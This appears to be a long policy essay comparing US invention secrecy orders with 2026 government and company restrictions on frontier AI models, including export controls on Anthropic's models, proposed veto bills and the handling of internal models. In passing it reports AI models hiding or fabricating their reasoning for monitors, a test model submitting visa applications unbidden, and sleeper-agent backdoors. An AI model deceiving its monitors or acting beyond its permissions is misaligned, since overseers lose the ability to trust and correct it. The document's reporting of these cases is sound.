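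The pressure to release models is easier to measure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs products to sell. OpenAI's framework even lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, although OpenAI must announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than the rival's and find that overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

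Developers can also largely choose what to explain. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but that promise may not cover a model it never deploys. Most of what outsiders know about the three autumn holds comes from short company statements. Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but noted that the released information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

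Several employees at AI companies felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), The News International's summary of the report by Mills that Axios published on November 24, 2026. Researchers also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

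It is hard to know how widely staff share these views. But if the point about hidden reasoning is right, it weakens the best argument for letting the developer judge whether to release a model. Part of a developer's advantage is that it can read the intermediate reasoning a model writes while working on a problem. If that written reasoning conceals the model's actual reasoning, the developer loses some of this advantage and could release the model in good faith based on misleading evidence.

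Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." Amodei's announcement came six days later. OpenAI had faced a related complaint in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders of its research on cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

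Within two months of that dispute, Jain explained why OpenAI had stopped a launch, so the safety staff evidently kept some influence. The autumn holds show that companies sometimes hold a model back despite commercial pressure. It is unclear how often they release one despite a warning, because a company announces the launches it stops but has little reason to publicise a warning it overruled. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision but did not want such choices to depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, went further and called for governments to set enforceable limits.

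## When a government can hold a model back

The United States has no federal law written to block dangerous AI models, but the government has already blocked two. On June 2, 2026, the Trump administration announced a voluntary review for models with strong hacking abilities. Ten days later, it used export control law against Anthropic's newest models, which is the closest thing so far to a secrecy order on an AI model.

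### The voluntary review

President Trump created the review in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and codebreaking agency, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models."

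A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development will qualify. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may let officials help choose those partners. These steps are optional, and the order's section on frontier models disclaims any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

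That disclaimer applies only to its own section. Another clause, standard in executive orders, preserves every department's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department already had broad powers over exports.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, warned that a dangerous model could still go unreviewed if its developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the reviewers ran out of time. The criteria are narrow in one way, because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model, and neither would being as unreliable as GPT-6.1 Astra.

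### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

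At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted the letter as imposing the requirement "until further notice" and threatening criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice.

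Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and used export law because it was the tool they had. An official had told Axios that the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. That fits Transformer's reading, although it doesn't prove that Lutnick knew a rule about foreigners would also cut off Americans.

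### What each side said about the danger

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he gave no facts to support this. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

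The official who spoke to Axios gave a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could address Sacks's complaint by fixing a weak filter, but nothing it did to Fable 5 would make government networks safer.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the bypass had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It objected to withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, and said that applying this standard generally would stop every developer from releasing new models.

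Anthropic's later tests support its view of this bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, thought both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party, but its claims are specific, and the government did not publish an evaluation to compare them with.

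In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

The history between the government and Anthropic makes the government's motive harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this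 shows that the security concern was invented, but a written standard applied to every developer would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Commerce had often sent such letters to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters take effect at once, without the public comment period that a regulation would need.

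Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds Commerce cited for the controls. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services.

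Lawyers' main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights stay on the company's machines. Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

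Commerce could respond that access to a model gives away some of the technology behind it if distillation works well enough. Distillation means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training a rival model on the replies. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States does not cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

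Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop cyberattack tools. That could justify keeping those answers from foreigners. But to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not reliably stop such answers, which was the fact in dispute.

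The letter was also very broad. The military intelligence rule concerns listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's restriction applied equally to civilians from countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

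On June 18, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler answered a month later that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### How Commerce lifted the controls

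Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

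Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

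In return, Anthropic provided the filter and agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. It also promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint work. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

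The mention of future models is the most important of these terms. Executive Order 14409 made cooperation before release optional, but within a month a leading developer had promised to cooperate as part of getting its products back.

### Next to a secrecy order

Like a secrecy order, the June directive is meant to keep a technology from foreign militaries by restricting the person who has it, but the two follow quite different procedures.

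| | Secrecy order on a private invention | Directive of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Disclosure "would be detrimental" to national security | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence, plus a power over technologies essential to national security |
| Issuer | The Commissioner of Patents, after a defence agency's finding | The Commerce Secretary |
| Notice | A mailed order, normally before publication | 90 minutes, three days after release |
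| Duration | One year, renewable | "Until further notice"; 18 days in practice |
| Appeal | To the Secretary of Commerce | No separate appeal reported; Anthropic could apply to Commerce for a licence |
| Compensation | A claim under section 183 | None reported |

Neither standard is demanding, and Lutnick did not explain what made the risk unacceptable. But a secrecy order at least passes through two offices, and an inventor can appeal it to the Secretary of Commerce. In June, the Secretary imposed the restriction himself.

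In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Congressman Liccardo, 2026), House members asked what criteria Commerce would use to rescind the requirement, how long a decision would take and who would make it. Their questions show that people outside the administration knew little about how the requirement could be lifted. The Invention Secrecy Act at least specifies who decides and when an agency must review a secrecy order.

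Yet Anthropic was free within 18 days, while Conductron waited more than eleven years. The procedure probably deserves little credit for that.

Anthropic complained publicly, its customers noticed immediately that the models were gone, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. By contrast, an inventor under a secrecy order is not allowed to tell anyone what the government has suppressed.

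### How voluntary the review is

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would delay the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. It would first release it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release in the coming weeks. Its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

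OpenAI agreed to this before the voluntary framework existed. The departments had until August 1 to design it. Nobody reported a letter or a threat of penalties, but OpenAI's main rival had just lost two products for two weeks after reportedly turning down a similar request.

In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. So a developer that skips the review breaks no law, but it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

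Companies do have their own reasons to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with the government well before June, and government specialists may know of threats that a company does not. But the review doesn't assure companies that the government won't restrict a model later. If the person close to Anthropic was right, Fable 5 had gone through government testing and received approval, and Commerce still restricted it three days after release.

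### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump signed a new executive order and an accord with AI chief executives. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined the accord. Amazon, whose researchers had set off the June dispute, did not. The accord contained four commitments and no deadlines, and Trump called it "morally binding."

As a follow-up, Trump named a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

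Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI task force starts work* that, at that first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, bypassed safeguards and similar problems. The Force's leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated." They had just dealt with their first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

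In early December, the six companies agreed to deadlines for their safety pledges. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

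These dated commitments concern how a company supervises itself. An auditor might find a model too dangerous to release, but the December list does not oblige the company to act on that finding. To issue a binding refusal, the government would still need something like the June letter.

### Three bills that would create a veto

Several members of Congress want to replace that improvised power with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

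| | Who could block a model | On what test | Who would evaluate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, alongside safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | The government, by withholding approval | Approval required before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | The government | A dangerous model, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

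Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, have outlined the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released by Jacobs's office, describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," and civil penalties for violations. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release. That goes further than the June directive, which left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models.

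The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models may grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that the emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model without most of the standards and testing meant to guide the decision. He would have a clearer legal basis than Lutnick had in June, but not much more guidance.

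Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the administration already does. Officials have to act to stop something under a secrecy order or the June directive, but under MONITOR a model would stay unreleased until they approved it. An overworked regulator could therefore block a model just by being slow.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described the July version, H.R. 9925, as possibly the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI. Trahan wrote that version with Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised one.

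Hashim and colleagues mention no time limit on a block under any of the bills. Under MONITOR, a block would end with approval, but there is no obvious date for that. A missing limit would probably matter, since there were decades when secrecy orders stayed in force without yearly renewal.

Two other drafts would give courts a role. Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed letting the government block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge the decision in federal court, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft under which a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*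 (The News International, 2026).

That is a far stricter test than any secrecy order has to meet, and the bypass that prompted the June letter would probably not have met it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He has a point, particularly about timing, because people may already have been using the model for weeks by the time a threat is imminent.

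### Whether the government should have a veto

Supporters of a veto point out that a company decides whether to release a model while people outside it bear much of the risk. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups argued that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

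Anthropic agrees with the principle. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, with protection against political favouritism. A veto could also ease the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because a rule could stop every American developer at the same point.

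Critics reply that all software has flaws. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government should be able to switch off an American company's model whenever somebody finds one. If an imperfect safeguard justifies a block, officials can block any model, since even Anthropic thinks no model's filters can stop every attempt to get around them. A block also takes the model away from people who use it to find and repair security flaws. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by R Street called the June directive an "own goal" for national defence.

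Those objections are strongest against a veto where the standard is vague and one official decides. A statute could require evidence that a model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, and could let defenders keep access during a block. Commerce did something close to the latter on June 26, after two weeks.

Better drafting would not solve the problem of foreign competitors. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on products such as night vision equipment and satellites encouraged other countries to develop their own. He thinks loose controls are dangerous too, because technology sold widely will reach China and Russia, and he sees neither approach as clearly better. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from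 spreading, but that the United States can regulate it at home without stifling competition.

The further ahead the blocked model is of foreign ones, the less this weakens the case for a veto. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report, so withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from a foreign attacker who knew where to look. Blocking a model with a capability that no foreign model has might give defenders several months to repair software, which is roughly what the official who spoke to Axios had in mind.

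A veto before release would also be harder for the public to judge than the one in June. Hundreds of millions of people could have noticed that Fable 5 was gone, and their complaints gave both sides a reason to settle quickly. If a model had never come out, nobody outside the company and its testers would miss it. The developer might prefer not to complain, because it would need the same officials to approve its next model.

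## Who may use a secret invention or an unreleased model

A secret invention or a withheld model usually still has a small group of users. Conductron sold its radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 under a secrecy order, and Apple and Google had access to Claude Mythos Preview when the public did not. The government decides who gets access to a secret invention, while AI developers have mostly made that decision for their own models, which their staff can always use.

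### Three types of order

The Patent Office issues three types of secrecy order, which differ in how much they still let the inventor do. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, part of the examiners' manual, defines the three types, and USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) explains the reasoning behind them.

| | Material | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
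| Type I | Unclassified technology with military or space uses, subject to export control | Make and sell it, at home or abroad, with any export licence required, if all parties know of the order |
| Type II | Classified or classifiable material whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department | Share it under the ordinary rules for classified information |
| Type III | Other material that would be harmful to disclose | Tell nobody new without the Commissioner's written consent, unless the order includes a permit |

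A company under a Type I order can run a fairly normal business. It can't publish, but otherwise it mainly has to obey export law, which it had to do anyway. It may also apply for patents in some of the 18 countries that have reciprocal security agreements with the United States.

Type III, the strictest order, often falls on the inventors least equipped to deal with it. According to the 1991 account, the government can't classify an invention in which it has no property interest, so it forbids disclosure instead of requiring the inventor to protect the invention as classified material. A defence contractor with cleared staff can therefore keep developing a sensitive device under a Type II order, while a private inventor with a similar device under a Type III order can't explain it to a new employee.

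The Patent Office often relaxes a Type III order with Permit A. The US Patent Office's *Secrecy Order* from the Second World War, on a cipher machine by the Army codebreakers William Friedman and Frank Rowlett, contains an early version of this permit. Friedman and Rowlett could discuss the machine with government officials directly concerned with it. They could also tell the minimum necessary number of people "of known loyalty and discretion" who were helping to develop, make or use it for the government. If an American official asked in writing, they could also tell an allied government's representatives, whose names they were then supposed to send to the Commissioner.

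The permit kept the invention in use, but for only one customer. An inventor who wants to tell anyone else must petition the Commissioner and explain why. To file abroad, the inventor must also name everyone who will handle the papers on the way and vouch for their loyalty and integrity. Companies that routinely share secret applications can ask for a general permit, but it ordinarily covers only people with a high enough security clearance.

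### The government as a user

The government can also use a secret invention. Friedman and Rowlett's order suggested that they offer their machine to the government for possible use in the war. The 1951 Act dropped that voluntary step because the Commissioner now shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies anyway. The agencies may then use the invention before a patent issues without facing an infringement suit, according to the Second Circuit's *Farrand Optical Co., Inc. v. the United States of America* (1963). The inventor can still claim payment.

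Farrand made a gun sight that let a B-29 crew scan a whole hemisphere from the nose of the aircraft. Farrand itself requested the secrecy order, because its Air Force contracts prohibited the disclosure a patent would bring. The order lasted from February 1949 to December 1954. Meanwhile, the Air Force had concluded that Farrand couldn't make enough sights and, with Farrand's agreement, brought in Eastman Kodak as a second supplier. Between 1950 and 1960 the government bought about $25 million worth of sights from Farrand and more than $45 million worth of sights and parts from Kodak.

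Like Conductron, Farrand could do business under secrecy because the government wanted its product, although Kodak received the larger share of the spending.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

The outside users of Mythos Preview belong to Project Glasswing, the partner programme that Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic wanted organisations whose software or infrastructure many people depend on, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Besides the companies already named, Anthropic listed Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners.

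Anthropic offered the partners up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations. Much of the world's shared software depends on volunteers who couldn't otherwise afford to scan it with an expensive model.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. The first group had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, good evidence that restricted access can still do a lot of public good. The new organisations included power, healthcare and communications organisations, but Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Thieves would learn from a public list where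 to look for a way in. But without one, a hospital that was left out can't see whether similar hospitals got access.

The new partners came from more than 15 countries, all friendly to the United States according to press reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Of the 14 countries it names, 11 are among the 18 where the holder of a Type I order may be able to file for a patent. The exceptions are India, New Zealand and Switzerland. Anthropic chose its own partners, while the Patent Office's list rests on formal security agreements, but they trusted roughly the same countries.

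Anthropic has also kept later versions of Mythos restricted, although the announcements collected in its *Claude Mythos 5.2* mention a goal of broader access.

### When officials choose

For a few days in June, the US government took over from Anthropic in deciding who could use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department let the company restore access only to a list of approved US organisations. Less than four weeks earlier, Anthropic had been extending Glasswing across more than 15 countries.

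Officials have some advantages in choosing who gets access, since they may know which power company foreign hackers are targeting or that an applicant has ties to a hostile government. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating access as a national security question leaves the decision to a few people using criteria that outsiders can't see. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in a published law.

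RUSI expects that allies who can lose access to a model overnight will have a reason to build their own or to rely on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It also worries that governments could shape what a company sells. Being a trusted partner of the US government may help a company win contracts, and without a shared standard each developer has to negotiate alone.

RUSI doesn't object to tiers of access as such, and it is nearly as critical of developers' own ad hoc arrangements. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is denied access. Neither Glasswing nor the June list answers these questions well. The rules on permits at least set out how an inventor can ask for another person to be given access to the invention.

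### The model that stays inside

A company's own staff usually have a new model before anyone else. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. The institute's *Under the Radar* acknowledges that part of that gap is routine. Engineers need time to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

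But a company can also use those months to develop its next model. Unlike Farrand's gun sight, a withheld model can help build its successor by writing code and running experiments. The institute cites Anthropic's report that its output of production code per employee in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the pre-2025 average, and that AI wrote more than 80% of that code.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, and early results from a test by the research organisation Epoch AI point to limits. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it can't yet. But a tool can give a company a lead over competitors who lack it without replacing the company's researchers.

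A private inventor under a Type III order gets no such advantage from secrecy. A developer's advantage grows as models get better at research, so withholding a model may be cautious towards the public and still speed up the development of something more dangerous.

Internal use has its own risks. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points to theft and to models that are untrustworthy because someone sabotaged them or training went wrong. Researchers showed in 2024 that they could create "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests and misbehave only under specific conditions. Such a model could pass the flaw on to successors it helped train.

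The America First Policy Institute also warns of malicious employees, since staff typically use internal models without the restrictions that customers face. It found a gap in the June export controls, too. Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully have used a more capable successor. Some reports suggested that one finished training later that month.

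### What researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, half a year before Mythos Preview, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from the rest of industry or from nonprofits. One question was whether companies would release models able to contribute meaningfully to AI research.

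Twenty people gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that it would vary by company. The study also reports that 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. Some of the people with mixed answers would fit that looser description, which may explain most of the gap between 10 and 17.

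The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Limited computing power came up in 10, because a chip that serves a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Keeping capabilities from spreading came up in only six interviews, so these researchers mostly expected companies to withhold models for reasons other than public safety.

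However, participants in 10 interviews cited the need for revenue as a reason companies might not keep such a system secret. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growth. Participants in seven interviews mentioned government intervention, and one predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself.

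The sample was small and not random. The researchers invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Still, some participants predicted that companies would sell weaker versions of their models and keep the full capabilities in-house, and less than a year later Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Telling the government

The America First Policy Institute offers three ways to make sure officials know about internal models. The government could read Executive Order 14409's voluntary review as covering any model that matches or beats the company's previous best on the classified benchmark, whether or not the company plans to release it. The President could require companies to give the government access to such models. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do and how much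 computing power they devote to them.

Compulsory access would prevent companies from opting out, but it would also give the government the same exclusive tool. The institute considers this an advantage, since agencies could use the model to protect their networks. However, several participants in Field and colleagues' study feared that the first company or nation to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead. Companies could instead report on the model without handing it over, and almost all the participants favoured some kind of transparency. But officials would still need the power to act on an alarming report.

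AI Frontiers argues that internal models should face oversight, just as a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens does even if it sells nothing. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block releases, and he now wants that power to cover internal training and use too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects officials to make contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is still immature, but he trusts the companies even less to judge their own risks.

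### Slowing research done with new models

Other proposals would limit what a company can do with its best models. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up with capabilities. The hard part is choosing a limit that a company can measure and that tracks the danger.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that basing limits on loss has drawbacks. One likely problem is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes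 after pretraining and gives a model much of its skill at coding and science, so a company could stay under the limit and still build a model that is much better at AI research.

A waiting period is simpler. Amodei proposes that a significantly more capable model should not help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Lifland's group estimates that this rule, if it started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland likes the approach but wants a longer wait.

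Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that this would cause delays of about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work, if Anthropic keeps the rule in place as progress accelerates. These are uncertain medians from modeling, but well above the two or three days the group expects from Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining.

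In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would lead to an AI that nobody can stop. Six 14-day waits would delay that AI by 84 days if all progress stopped during each wait, but researchers could carry on with the previous model. He also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do, because he believes a company on course to destroy the world should slow down regardless of what others do.

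Amodei responds to calls for a full stop by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a reason not to fall far behind, but it is a weaker argument against waiting a month or two if American companies have a large enough lead. Lifland thinks the American lead over China is too short for the years of slowdown he considers necessary, so he wants an international agreement as well.

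Any of these limits would be difficult to enforce. One frontier company researcher told Field and colleagues that verifying compliance with fixed limits on AI research would be "a nightmare." A waiting period also depends on which models count as advancing the frontier, and a company that improves its models in many small steps could argue that no single step does. Anthropic's rule restricts only capabilities research, so staff may still use the new model for other work on the company's systems during the 14 days.

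## What is written down and what is made public

The government keeps a file on every invention under a secrecy order, but the public sees little more than a yearly count. The public often knows that an AI model is restricted but knows much less about the rules behind the restriction.

### The file and the totals

The file on a secret invention should hold the application, the secrecy order, the name of the agency that sponsored it, each yearly renewal, any permits and petitions, and the names of foreign nationals who already knew of the invention. From these records, an official could work out who wanted the secrecy, how long it had lasted and who knew about the invention.

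Outsiders can't get the file, because the Patent Office keeps it in confidence and the inventor may not share it. Old orders sometimes become public, like the wartime one on Friedman and Rowlett's cipher machine, but far too late for anyone to challenge them.

Outsiders get yearly totals of secrecy orders, mostly because the Federation of American Scientists keeps requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). This law lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which may refuse only on certain grounds. Steven Aftergood maintains the federation's table, which lists the orders in force, the new and rescinded ones, their types, their sponsors and the number imposed on private inventors.

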